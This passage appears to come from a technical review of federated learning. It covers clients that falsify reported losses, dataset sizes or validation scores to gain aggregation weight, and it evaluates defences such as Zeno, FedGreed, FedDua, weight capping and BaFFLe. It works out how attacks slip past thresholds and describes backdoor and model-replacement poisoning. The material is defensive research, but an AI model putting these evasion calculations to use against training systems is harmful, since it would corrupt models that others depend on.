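These limits undermine the reason for leaving larger lies out of the FedLAW test, in which 40% of clients were malicious. If the attackers had reported losses two standard deviations below the honest mean, those losses would have had a z-score of only −0.96 and been one MAD below the median. Neither filter would have removed them at any usual cut-off. The server could remove them if it knew the honest mean and standard deviation, but that would require already knowing which clients were honest.

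Liars in the majority determine the median itself, which is also why FedAsl failed in the test by Wu and colleagues.

### How much room honest losses leave

How far a client can understate its loss without being noticed depends on how much honest clients' losses vary. In the measurements mentioned earlier, Parsa and colleagues found that under a backdoor attack, honest clients' expected losses differed from their mean by an average of 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on MNIST.

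The median distance was 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.034 on MNIST. Averaged over five runs, the distance did not exceed 0.065 in any round on CIFAR-10 or 0.155 on MNIST. If the losses follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 1.25 times the average distance, or about 0.013 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on MNIST.

A single lying client that stays within three standard deviations can under-report its training loss by about 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on MNIST. Under ARFL with $\lambda = M$, even under-reporting by 0.15 would raise an average client's weight by at most 15%.

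With 80 liars among 200 clients, the MAD filter would accept larger lies, of about 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on MNIST according to the table. By the same calculation as before, a lie of 0.48 would initially offset FedLAW's penalty for reversed gradients unless the gradients were longer than about 11. The largest lie in the published test was about a tenth of that size.

Honest losses can also vary more at the start of training. In some MNIST runs the early distance was 0.33, which would allow even a single liar to under-report its loss by about 1.2. The spread soon narrowed, but FedLAW normally sets its weights during those early rounds.

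The spread of client losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to the spread on other data. Each simulation divided a single image dataset among the clients, so they differed mainly in which classes they held. Local training may also have made their losses more alike. If clients measured the loss during or after their three passes over the data, any client that held mostly one class, such as sevens, could soon reach a low loss by predicting that class.

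Real users' losses can differ much more. In the Spanish keyboard study by Ro and colleagues, the initial perplexities for Argentine and US Spanish correspond to losses of 4.03 and 3.79. This gap of 0.24 is between the averages of two large groups, and individual users probably differ more. A filter loose enough to accept all real users would also accept losses falsified by much larger amounts.

### Comparing a client with its own past

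Bhaskar and colleagues' detector compares each client's report with that client's previous one rather than with other clients' reports. In their test, the malicious client reported normally during a warm-up phase before it began altering its losses, which made the change easy to see.

The detector uses the relative change in reported loss, so it responds less to falls than to rises. A false rise from 0.5 to 2 is a change of 3, while a fall from 0.5 to 0 is a change of just under 1. No fall can exceed 1 because the loss can't go below 0. If the operator sets the upper threshold at 1 or more, the detector will never flag a sudden drop. Bhaskar and colleagues do not state the threshold they used.

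Once the server flags a client, it keeps the client's weight low for a fixed number of rounds after the last suspicious report, which makes it harder for the client to avoid the penalty by alternating between false and accurate reports. With five clients and a penalty factor of 0.1, the flagged client's weight would fall from 20% to 2.4%. A client that the detector never flags keeps its full weight.

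### Inflated losses

When a method gives more weight to clients with high losses, a client can gain weight by over-reporting its loss. *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020) tests this kind of false reporting on two fairness methods, Agnostic Federated Learning (AFL) and q-FedAvg, which multiplies a client's gradient by a power of its loss.

The experiment used Adult, a dataset for predicting people's incomes. The client holding the data of people with doctorates, an under-represented group, added a constant to its loss in every round. This does not change the gradient, so the attack falsified only the loss. The accuracy of both methods fell close to that of a model trained only on the doctorate data, which was the worst possible outcome.

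This is clearer evidence than either test above that a false loss alone can harm a model. The attackers in the FedLAW test also reversed their gradients, and Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison with FedAvg does not isolate the effect of the false reports.

AFL is especially vulnerable because it concentrates on whichever client reports the highest loss. A client that adds a large enough constant to its loss will always report the highest one, however well the model serves it. Under q-FedAvg with $q = 1$, a client that reports a loss of 10.5 instead of 0.5 multiplies its influence by 21.

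The paper's method, FedMGDA+, resists the attack because it never uses the reported losses. The server scales every gradient to length 1, which also cancels the effect of multiplying the loss by a constant. It then chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible, within a set distance of the default weights. The resulting step lowers every participating client's loss if the gradients are genuine and the step is small.

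False gradients could still do serious damage. Suppose nine clients send the same gradient and the tenth sends its reverse. Without a limit on the weights, FedMGDA+ would give the tenth client half the total weight, and the combined gradient would be zero. If each weight could differ from the default of 0.1 by at most 0.1, the model would move at 60% of the speed it would have if all ten clients were honest, compared with 80% under FedAvg.

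### Lying to be selected

A client can also over-report its loss to take part in more rounds. The survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to make their selection more likely. In its example, the server prefers small updates, so an attacker could insert a backdoor with a very low learning rate and be selected over honest clients.

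Suppose the server in Cho and colleagues' scheme draws 30 of 100 equally sized clients as candidates and selects the ten with the highest losses. An average client then takes part in 10% of rounds. A client that always reports a huge loss takes part whenever it is a candidate, in 30% of rounds. A version of the scheme that uses fewer resources relies on older losses and treats the loss of a client that has never taken part as infinite, so an attacker that can register new clients would get priority without lying about a loss.

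Lai and colleagues limit the effect of such false reports in Oort by capping scores, but the cap does not exclude the client that lies. If the cap is the 95th percentile, a client that reports a loss of 1,000 gets the same score as one at that percentile. It remains likely to be selected until Oort removes it for having taken part too often.

In *Noise-aware Client Selection for carbon-efficient Federated Learning via Gradient Norm Thresholding* (2026), six of 30 clients had noisy data and truthfully reported high losses. Oort's loss-based score consistently favoured these clients, and accuracy fell. Oort's removal rule did not stop this before the clients reached the participation limit. A client with clean data could get the same preference by reporting a falsely high loss, but the experiment did not test that.

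*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) describes a system in which the server selects the clients that report the highest losses. The server also averages the candidates' reported losses to judge the previous round. If the average has risen by more than a set factor, the server discards the model and returns to an earlier one.

A false high loss could therefore get a client selected and also make the server discard a good model. Suppose the candidates' average loss was 0.5 in the last round and the server allows it to rise by a factor of 1.5, to 0.75. If 19 of 20 candidates truthfully report 0.5 and one reports 6, the average is 0.78, and the server discards the model. Clients can also report falsely low losses to hide an attack. If an attack has doubled the true loss to 1 and five of the 20 candidates report 0, the average would be 0.75, and the server would keep the damaged model.

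### False scores for other clients' models

Some systems ask clients to test one another's updates. This stops a client from grading its own work, but the testers can lie too.

*FedBlock* (2024) describes a system in which verifiers score models and submit the scores to a program on a blockchain. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with a backdoor attack, 10%, 20% or 30% of the verifiers dishonestly submitted either random scores or reversed ones (1 for 0 and 0 for 1). The false scores reduced performance when anyone could be a verifier. When only clients with a trust score above 1/2 could verify, they had no effect on CIFAR-10 and little effect in the other tests.

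*FLShield* (2023) considers validators who change the scores only as much as they need to get a malicious model accepted, which is subtler than reporting random or reversed scores. They make the malicious models look better and the honest ones look worse, mainly on the classes where the malicious models do badly. A client does something similar when it reports a loss just below the honest average instead of 0.

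The choice of a threshold can also depend on honest scores. *Robust Blockchained Federated Learning with Model Validation and Proof-of-Stake Inspired Consensus* (2021) describes a system in which a validator rejects an update if a measured difference in accuracy exceeds 0.08. The designers chose this threshold from a 30-round run with three malicious devices. To keep the run simple, they had the malicious devices behave honestly when serving as validators.

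In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), randomly chosen clients test the new model on their own data and vote on it. The paper argues that attackers are increasingly unlikely to keep fooling all the voters as training continues. But attackers may need to succeed only once, since *Fast, Private, and Protected* reports that training may never recover its accuracy after a severe attack. If 30% of clients are malicious and the server draws five voters at random, malicious clients have a majority in 16% of rounds. With 15 voters, they still do in about 5%.

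## Experiments with false dataset sizes

FedAvg ignores losses but relies on the dataset sizes that clients report. It weights each client by its share of all the training examples, and the server cannot count these examples because it never sees them. A client can therefore gain weight by exaggerating how much data it has. Researchers have tested exaggerated dataset sizes more often than under-reported losses.

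### What an inflated size is worth

If $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data and one of them claims $k$ times its real amount, its weight is

$$\frac{k}{k+N-1}$$

If ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one claims to have 100 times as much as it does, it gets 100/109 of the weight, or 92%, and each of the others gets 0.9%. Claiming three times as much would give it 25%. As with the inverse rule for losses, a large enough lie can bring the client's weight arbitrarily close to 1. A false dataset size also has the same effect on the weight throughout training, whereas under ARFL a false loss of 0 raises the weight less once the honest losses have fallen.

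Some loss-based rules also use dataset sizes, so a client can falsify both. In ARFL, a client's weight is proportional to its dataset size multiplied by how far its loss lies below the cut-off. If all ten clients report the same loss and one claims 100 times its data, that client gets 92% of the weight at any $\lambda$. If it also reports a loss of 0 while the others report 2.3, it gets all the weight at $\lambda = M$. In FedCostWAvg, a client with a false loss got a weight of only about 0.53, because half of the formula depends on data size. Also claiming 100 times its data would raise its weight to 0.94.

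### Small datasets passed off as normal ones

*Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) calls lying about dataset size the weight attack. A client with little data can claim a normal amount, or a client with a normal amount can claim far more. Shi, Wan and colleagues tested only the first version because they expected a server to notice unusually large claims and ask for proof.

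Twenty clients trained a model on CIFAR-10. Regular clients had 2,500 images each and attackers had 100, but the server gave every client equal weight. The attackers otherwise trained as instructed. Eight attackers together held 2.6% of the images but got 40% of the weight.

The server used Multi-Krum or one of three other defences. FABA drops the updates farthest from the average, Median takes the middle value of each parameter, and Zeno scores updates on data the server holds. With ten attackers, accuracy was about 20% under Multi-Krum and FABA. Under Median and Zeno, it was about 10 points lower than without attackers. In another test, with eight attackers, the weight attack lowered accuracy under Multi-Krum and FABA by about 20 points, while flipped labels or sign-flipped models lowered it by 2 to 5 points.

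A client with 100 images takes few training steps per pass, so its parameters barely change. Updates from several such clients are close together, which is probably why Multi-Krum and FABA kept them and dropped updates from honest clients.

The results probably overstate the effect of the false sizes. Replacing ten regular clients with attackers also removes 24,000 of 50,000 training images, which would lower accuracy even if every client reported its true size. In their usual forms, Multi-Krum and Median ignore dataset sizes, so under those rules the attackers could have had the same influence without reporting false sizes. Shi and colleagues do not report a test in which the clients with 100 images declared their true size and the server weighted them accordingly.

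### Large claims within the normal range

Clients can sometimes claim large datasets without standing out. *UA-FedRec* (Yi, Yao and colleagues, 2022) attacked a system that learns to recommend news from users' clicks. The malicious clients, 1% of the total, claimed dataset sizes three standard deviations above the average.

In the data from Microsoft's news website, users had 3.1 examples on average, with a standard deviation of 3.0, so malicious clients falsely claimed to have about 12. That is nearly four times the average but far below the largest real dataset, which had 62 examples. In the data from Microsoft's news app, they claimed about 159, compared with an average of 23 and a maximum of 691. Such claims would raise the malicious clients' combined weight from 1% to about 3.7% on the website data and 6.4% on the app data.

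The attackers also sent harmful updates. For one of the two models tested on the website data, the chance of ranking a clicked story above an unclicked one fell from 66.7% to 55.8%, where 50% is guessing. It still fell to 57.0% when the server clipped the updates. The server multiplies each clipped update by the claimed dataset size, which clipping does not limit. The attack was weaker when Yi and colleagues left out the false sizes, so these contributed to the damage.

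These claimed sizes were also more extreme than the false losses in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which were at most one standard deviation below the honest clients' mean.

### Checking a claimed size against the training

A client with more data takes more training steps in one pass, and this should show in its update. FedDua, which Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*, propose, uses this to estimate the size of a client's dataset. If a client processes $R$ batches with step size $\eta$ and an average gradient $\bar g$, its parameters change by about $\eta R \bar g$. The number of batches is therefore roughly

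$$R \approx \frac{\|\Delta\theta\|}{\eta\,\|\bar g\|\,a}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the parameters over one pass. The adjustment factor $a$ corrects for the error that comes from reducing two long vectors to their lengths.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the average gradient has length 2, the parameters move by 0.8, and $a$ is 1. The client must have processed $0.8/(0.01 \times 2) = 40$ batches. With 50 images per batch, that makes 2,000 images, so a claim of 6,000 would be false.

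The client computes most of the inputs to this check. It sends its average gradient, and a small extra network on its device predicts $a$. The client trains this network to make the formula match its own data count. The server determines which values of $a$ are normal beforehand, using its own training runs. If a client's value looks abnormal, the server replaces the claimed size with the estimate, and it can exclude a client that keeps lying.

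In the experiments, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, and one client claimed three times its real amount of data. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy by 2.6 points under FedAvg and by 3.2 to 3.8 points under three other training methods. Accuracy also fluctuated more from round to round. With FedDua, accuracy stayed nearly the same as when every client was honest. FedDua's extra network added less than 10% to the clients' computation.

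This comparison changes only the reported size, so it is better evidence than the weight attack that a false size alone can harm a model. But the client in these tests lied about nothing else. If it also divided its reported average gradient by three, the formula would give 120 batches in the example and confirm the false claim of 6,000 images. It could still send a normal value of $a$. A client could also copy each of its images twice and train on all 6,000. Every number it sent would then be correct, although the copies would add no information.

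*A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) takes a different approach, in which the server allows less deviation in updates from clients that claim more data. (The Huber loss is part of the method for combining updates and is unrelated to the losses clients report.) An honest client's gradient is an average over its examples, so its typical distance from the true gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. A client that claims 100 times its real number of examples should therefore be ten times as close, so an attacker that exaggerates has to send a less harmful update. The method requires malicious clients to be a small share of all clients and to hold a small share of the examples. The square-root rule also assumes that clients' data are similar, since an honest client with a large but unusual dataset can send an update far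 from the rest.

### Limiting the sizes

A server can limit the effect of false sizes without finding out who is lying. Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*, reduce every claimed size above a limit $U$ to $U$. The operator first decides what fraction $p$ of clients may be malicious and what share $q$ of the total weight they may have. The server then picks the largest $U$ for which

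$$\frac{\text{sum of the } pN \text{ largest values of } \min(m_i, U)}{\text{sum of all values of } \min(m_i, U)} \le q$$

The malicious clients cannot have more weight than the same number of clients with the largest dataset sizes. If they make up at most a fraction $p$ of all clients, their combined weight is therefore at most $q$, whatever sizes they claim.

Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each, but one of them reports 10,000. With $p = 10\%$ and $q = 50\%$, the limit is 900 examples, which reduces that client's weight from 92% to 50%. With $q = 20\%$, the limit is 225 and the weight falls to 20%. The operator cannot set $q$ below $p$, because even with equal weights, a tenth of the clients have a tenth of the weight.

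The 2022 journal version proves that this rule reduces sizes by the smallest total amount of any rule that only reduces sizes and meets the limit. When there are too many clients to ask, the server can test a limit on a random sample of them, with a known probability of error.

A malicious share of 50% would still do severe damage if the server averaged the updates. Portnoy and colleagues therefore combine the limit with a robust method, such as a weighted median, which takes the value at which half the weight lies on either side. The limit is still necessary with a weighted median, because a client with more than half the weight would determine the result by itself.

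The experiments used Shakespeare's plays and MNIST, with dataset sizes that varied widely between clients. Either one attacker claimed 10 million examples, or 10% of the clients claimed 1 million each. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the single attacker had over 99% of the weight. In one attack, the malicious clients returned the server's model with all its signs reversed. In another, used only on MNIST, they trained on wrong labels. Without the limit on dataset sizes, even one attacker ruined training, including when the server used the median or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. With the limit set to $p = 10\%$ and $q = 50\%$, the median and the trimmed mean stayed accurate even when 10% of the clients were malicious. With plain averaging on MNIST, ignoring the sizes usually worked better than limiting them.

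The guarantee covers all clients together, but not the random selection of clients in each round. Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious, every client actually has 100 examples, and the limit on reported size is again 900. If the server picks ten clients and two of them are malicious, those two can get 69% of the weight in that round by each reporting 900 examples. At least two malicious clients would take part in about a quarter of rounds. Portnoy and colleagues saw occasional drops in accuracy with plain averaging, which they attribute to the random selection.

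The limit also reduces the weight of honest clients with large datasets, which changes the training objective. Portnoy and colleagues bound this change and warn that robust methods can be unfair to clients with under-represented data.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) describes an older rule that counts each user's examples only up to a fixed limit, to protect privacy by limiting any one person's influence on the model. With a limit of 100 in the ten-client example, the liar gets 10% of the weight, the same as every other client. False claims cannot change the limit, but the operator must know a reasonable dataset size in advance.

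### Announcing a false weight

In *Secure Weighted Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), Guo, Liu and colleagues deal with a lie that is closer to a false loss. The server computes a score for each client by adding two cross-entropy losses. One is the loss of the client's model on test data that the server holds, and the other is the loss of the shared model on the client's data. A low score brings a high weight:

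$$\text{weight} \;\propto\; m_i\, e^{c/E_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the score and $c$ is a positive constant. With $c = 1$ and ten equal clients, one that announced a score of 0.1 while the others had scores of 1 would get 99.9% of the weight.

The protocol protects each client's privacy in a way that also lets the client announce a false score. Each client encrypts its dataset once and its model in every round, and sends both to the server. The encryption lets the server add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones. With some help from the client, the server can compute an encrypted score without seeing the data. Only the client has the key, so the server sends the score back for the client to decrypt and announce.

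To check the announcement, the server encrypts the announced number with the client's public key and subtracts it from the encrypted score. If the client told the truth, the result is an encryption of 0. The client must then give a zero-knowledge proof of this, which does not reveal its private key. If the true score is 1.2 and the client announces 0.4, the difference is an encryption of 0.8, and the client cannot prove that it is 0, so the server rejects the number and leaves the client out of the aggregation. The client later gives a similar proof that the model it sends is the one the server scored, multiplied by the correct weight.

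The proofs show that the client decrypted the score correctly, but not that its data are real. A client could lower the second loss by including only examples that the shared model already gets right, and could increase $m_i$ by adding copies of them. This casts doubt on Guo and colleagues' assumption that clients encrypt their real data and models because they would not know how to change them to get a better score.

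The experiments measured running time and the amount of data sent, and did not test attacks. In the aggregation phase, the protocol took about 1.2 times as long as an existing secure aggregation method and sent 1.3 times as much data. The model was a logistic regression on credit card data. Although logistic regression is far simpler than a neural network, the server still had to replace part of the calculation with a polynomial approximation.

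### What carries over to losses

A cap on each client's weight limits the effect of both false dataset sizes and false losses, because it applies however the client got its weight. Portnoy and colleagues' rule would also work on scores computed from losses. In the earlier example of the inverse rule, the liar has a score of 100 and the nine honest clients have 0.43 each. If no client may have more than 20% of the weight, the server reduces every score above 0.98 to 0.98, and the liar's weight falls from 96% to 20%. But a cap does not stop a client with bad data from reporting an ordinary loss, or one with 100 images from claiming the usual 2,500.

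Plausibility checks work better for reported dataset sizes than for reported losses. Exaggerating a dataset's size benefits a client most when the claim is enormous, and an operator could often spot such a claim by knowing roughly how many scans a hospital makes or how much a person types. The size of a dataset also changes slowly, so an auditor could check it once. The false loss that benefits a client most is close to 0, which honest training can also reach. As McMahan, Ramage and colleagues note, image-recognition networks can memorise arbitrary labels, so even a client with wrong labels could truthfully report a very low loss after enough local training. A reported loss near 0 is suspicious early in training, when the other clients' losses are still high, but much less so later.

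Checking a client's claim against its update also works in part for reported losses. The inequality used earlier for FedLAW limits the squared length of a client's gradient to at most $2L$ times its loss, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient changes. A client that reports a loss of exactly 0 should therefore send a gradient of 0. If $L = 10$, a client that reports a loss of 0.05 should send a gradient of length at most 1. This check would expose some extreme lies, but the server rarely knows $L$ for a neural network. The bound also applies to a single gradient measured on the same model as the loss, so it does not directly cover parameters returned after several passes over the data.

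A server can also ignore the values that clients report. In Portnoy and colleagues' experiments without malicious clients, ignoring dataset sizes made the model less accurate, especially when the server aggregated updates with the median. An ARFL server that ignored losses would lose its protection against corrupted data.

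## Tests and running systems in which someone else measures the loss

A server that distrusts reported losses can ignore them and test the updates itself. It needs some labelled data of its own, and proceeds in three steps once the clients have replied:

1. For each client, it makes a trial model by applying only that client's update to the current model.
2. It runs every trial model on its own data and computes the average loss.
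3. It uses these losses to rank the clients, to drop some of them, or to set their aggregation weights.

When someone else measures the loss, a client gains nothing by reporting a false one, because the loss it reports isn't used. It can change the measured loss only by changing its update.

In ARFL, clients report the loss of the server's model on their own data. This test measures the loss of the client's model on the server's data, so the server can use the result in place of a client's report but cannot use it to check whether the report was true.

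### Early versions

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, give each update $u$ the score

$$f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\|u\|^2$$

where $x$ is the current model, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $f_r$ is the average loss on a few examples that the server draws at random. The first two terms give the fall in loss that the update produces. The last is a small penalty on long updates, because a short harmful update does less damage and the good ones can cancel it more easily. The server drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

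Most earlier defences compared updates with one another and needed an honest majority. Zeno needs only one honest client, provided that $b$ is at least the number of bad updates. Setting $b$ well above that number loosens the convergence bound, because the server averages fewer updates and may throw away good ones. With 20 clients, 12 of them bad, the noise term in Xie and colleagues' bound is 20 times as large at $b = 16$ as at $b = 12$.

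In 2020, Fang and colleagues proposed a related test called loss-function-based rejection. For each client, the server combines the updates with and without that client's update and measures the loss both times. It then rejects the clients whose updates raise the loss most.

### A claimed loss of 0.01 and a measured loss of 3.0

Suppose the current model has a loss of 0.6 on the server's data. Nine of ten clients report a loss of 0.5, and each of their updates lowers the loss on the server's data to 0.5. The tenth reports 0.01, but its update raises the loss on the server's data to 3.0.

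If the server weighted each client by the inverse of its reported loss, the tenth client would get 85% of the total weight. In FedLBW, the method of Kundroo and colleagues, the server applies the same formula to losses it measures itself. The tenth client then has a score of 1/3 and each of the others has a score of 2, so the tenth client gets 1.8% of the total weight.

Zeno gives each of the nine updates a score of 0.1 and the tenth a score of −2.4, before the penalty for length. The server drops the tenth if $b$ is at least 1.

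*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* describes a method that needs no such setting. The server splits the measured losses into two groups with the 2-means algorithm, then averages the models in the low group. The algorithm starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, assigns every loss to the nearer centre, and moves each centre to the average of its group. In the example, the tenth client is alone in the high group, so it gets no weight.

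*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes a second method from the same team. The server sorts the models by measured loss and starts with the best one. It adds the next best to the average, measures the loss of that average, and continues as long as the loss keeps falling. If the average of the nine honest models has a loss of 0.45 and adding the tenth model would raise it to 0.6, the server stops at nine.

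All four methods greatly reduce the tenth client's influence or remove it. But an honest client could also produce the gap between 0.01 and 3.0 if it held only sevens and measured its loss after training. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 on sevens and 0.036 on all other images, its loss is 0.01 on this client's data and 3.0 on a balanced set of digits.

### Why one honest client can be enough

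The argument for these methods assumes that the loss measured on the server's data is always within $\delta$ of the true loss, meaning the average loss on all the data the model is for. If the server adopted the model with the lowest measured loss, that model's measured loss would be no higher than any honest model's, so its true loss could be at most $2\delta$ higher. With $\delta = 0.1$ and an honest model whose true loss is 0.5, the adopted model's true loss would be at most 0.7, even if it came from an attacker.

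The server averages several models, and an average of neural networks can be worse than each of them. FedGreed tests the average itself, so the final model never has a higher measured loss than the best single one. The clustering method has no such test, and cooperating attackers can exploit how it forms groups. Suppose five honest models have losses of 0.5, four malicious ones have losses of 3.0, and a fifth attacker sends a useless model with a loss of 100. The 2-means algorithm puts the useless model in a group by itself and the remaining nine together. The server then averages those nine, four of which (44%) are malicious. FedGreed would not accept the malicious models unless adding them lowered the measured loss.

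### Results against real attacks

The clustering experiments used ten clients, five of them malicious. The experimenters divided the data at random, so all clients had a similar mix of classes. The attacks began in round 15 of 50. With clustering, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67% without an attack and about 65% when the attackers flipped labels, reversed the signs of their updates or added random noise. With plain averaging, accuracy fell to 32%, 2% and 12% respectively under these attacks.

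Multi-Krum, which compares updates and needs no server data, did just as well on CIFAR-10, although the experimenters had to supply the number of attackers. On MNIST with flipped labels, it fell to 50%, while the clustering method stayed at 98%. The malicious updates there probably resembled one another more than the honest ones did, which causes errors in a method that selects similar updates but does not affect a test on the server's data.

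Kritharakis and colleagues tested FedGreed under harder conditions, with heterogeneous data and up to eight attackers among ten clients. The attacks began in round 10 of 50. The table gives average accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 during the attack. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Attack | Attackers | Mildly uneven data: FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Plain average | Very uneven data: FedGreed | Multi-Krum | Plain average |
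|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 3 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 53.8 | 43.5 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Flipped labels | 5 | 61.6 | 22.7 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Flipped labels | 8 | 52.5 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 13.3 |
| Random noise | 3 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 23.8 | 10.1 |
| Random noise | 5 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 16.2 | 10.6 |
| Random noise | 8 | 32.8 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

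Without attackers, FedGreed scored about 65% on the mildly uneven data and 50% on the very uneven data. On the mildly uneven data, five attackers lowered its score by only a few points, and with eight it still scored far higher than the other methods.

Across Kritharakis and colleagues' three datasets, FedGreed's accuracy was below 20% in seven of the nine tests that combined random noise with very uneven data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it reached 19% with three attackers, compared with 80% for Multi-Krum. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that when each client has very unusual data, even the best single model makes little progress on the server's data, so a malicious model can match or beat it.

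For example, an honest client that has only images of cats and dogs may train a model that gives these two classes a probability of 0.9 and the correct class of any other image a probability of 0.001. On server data with ten equally common classes, this model's loss is about 5.5. A ruined model that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3, so the server would prefer it. The guarantee still holds, but it ensures only a model about as good as the best honest client's, and here all the honest clients' models are bad. The server could refuse any new model that is worse than the current one, but training would stop if every candidate failed this check.

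None of these experiments included a false reported loss or needed to, since the server would not have used it. The attacks do include bad updates, which a dishonest client can still send.

### How much data the server needs

The server in Zeno's experiments scored each update on only four images. In theory one is enough, because the speed of convergence in Xie and colleagues' bound does not depend on how noisy the measured loss is. The server scores all the updates in a round on the same images, so an unusually difficult image affects every score.

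But the server needs more than the four images it scores with, because it draws new ones in every round, and the theory requires them to represent all the data that the model is for. When clients have different kinds of data, Xie and colleagues assume that the server has the entire training set, as in a volunteer computing project that hands out parts of a dataset. A hospital network that uses federated learning because nobody may pool the patients' scans cannot meet this condition.

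FedLBW's server held 1,000 images for each task, or 100 per class for CIFAR-10. Ten of 100 clients took part in each round. On the most uneven version of CIFAR-10, FedLBW reached 58.6% accuracy and FedAvg reached 51.0%. On the least uneven version, they reached 77.3% and 75.7%. These results show that measured losses can be useful weights even when all clients are honest, but Kundroo and colleagues did not test attackers.

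They did test what happens when the server's data differ from the clients'. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72.2% when the server had a suitable set of images, 72.3% when the classes in its set were very unequal in size, and 71.6% when its images were artificially brightened. Accuracy was still 70.0% when the server held photographs of house numbers, although the model was learning to recognise animals and vehicles. FedAvg reached 67.6% in the main experiment.

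This robustness is less reassuring than it looks, because a loss on house numbers cannot show whether a model recognises cats. FedLBW must have stayed ahead of FedAvg in that test for some reason other than judging the clients' work accurately, possibly because it ignores dataset sizes. Ranking the clients by their loss on house numbers also gave a very different order from ranking them by their loss on suitable images, with a rank correlation of only 0.42, where 1 would mean the same order. That did little harm when every client was honest, but a server that had to find attackers with such a ranking would make many mistakes.

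The server's data also have to stay secret. Kundroo and colleagues suggest that a server can take them from public collections, but an attacker may be able to get the same images. The attacker could then train a model to memorise those 1,000 images and behave badly on everything else. If that model's measured loss were 0.001 and nine honest clients each scored 0.5, FedLBW would give the attacker 98% of the weight. Zeno reduces this risk by drawing the test examples after the updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot prepare for particular ones. This works well if the server draws from a large collection, since a model that did well on all of it would have learned something useful.

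### Unusual clients

These tests can still penalize honest clients with unusual data. A hospital that treats mostly children may send an update that improves the model for children and makes it slightly worse for adults. If the server's scans all come from adults, however many there are, the measured loss rises, and the server gives the hospital's update less weight or excludes it.

The rules differ in how harshly they treat such a client. Zeno always removes $b$ updates, even if nobody is malicious. The clustering method always forms two groups, so it removes someone whenever the measured losses are not all equal. This hardly mattered in its experiments, where accuracy without attackers was 67.0%, compared with 67.3% for plain averaging, but all the clients had similar data. FedGreed can keep everyone if every addition helps. FedLBW never removes anyone, so an honest client whose update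 scores 3.0 keeps the 1.8% weight from the earlier example. Attackers also benefit from this. If four of ten clients send updates that score 3.0 and the others score 0.5, the four together have 10% of the weight.

### The cost of testing every update

The server has to run a separate trial model for every client, so the work grows in proportion to the number of clients. In Zeno's experiments, the server tested 20 updates and the current model on four images, which took 84 single-image evaluations per round. FedLBW needed 10,000, for ten clients and 1,000 images. FedGreed could need 95,000, because the server may test ten single models and up to nine averages, each on 5,000 images.

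Kundroo and colleagues consider the extra computation for their test negligible for a server. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the ten clients together trained on about 15,000 images per round, counting each of three passes over the data. Training on an image takes roughly three times as much computation as evaluating it, so the server's test added a little over a fifth to the clients' total. A server with good hardware can handle that, but with 5,000 phones in a round, the same test would take five million evaluations.

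A server can save work by using fewer images, testing a random selection of clients or, in FedGreed, considering only the few best models for the average. Kritharakis and colleagues note that this last shortcut may slow training, but the guarantee still holds.

### Hidden triggers

An update can have a low loss on ordinary data and still be harmful. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains on a mixture of correct examples and examples that contain a secret feature and have the label the attacker wants. The resulting model works normally unless the feature is present. If none of the server's images contain it, the malicious update can score as well as an honest one.

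Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) point out in *BaFFLe* that a defender cannot measure how well a backdoor works, because only the attacker knows which inputs activate it. More ordinary data will not solve this, so the server has to look for side effects of the backdoor or try to trigger it.

In a strong version of the attack, called model replacement, a single attacking client can enlarge its update so that the new shared model is almost exactly its own after one round. Limits on weight and on the length of updates therefore remain useful even when the server tests every update.

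### The conflict with secure aggregation

An update can reveal information about the client's data, so many designs use secure aggregation. The server can then recover only the sum of the updates and cannot make a separate trial model for each client, which rules out all four methods in the example.

As a compromise, the server could divide clients into small groups, use secure aggregation within each, and test each group's combined update. But a single attacker can spoil its group's update. If 30% of clients are malicious and the server forms groups of five at random, only about 17% of the groups will contain no attacker. Smaller groups would be more likely to contain no attacker, but they would hide each client's update less well.

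The score could also be computed on encrypted models, as in Guo and colleagues' protocol, but this would be much harder for a neural network than for the logistic regression they used.

BaFFLe tests only the combined model, which makes it compatible with secure aggregation. If the model seems poisoned, the server discards it and keeps the previous one. This also discards the honest clients' work from that round, and the test does not identify which client was responsible.

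### Letting other clients judge

In each round of BaFFLe, the server sends the new shared model to randomly chosen clients, who test it on their own private data and vote on whether to accept it. Together, these clients have far more varied data than the server could collect, which also helps with the problem of unusual clients.

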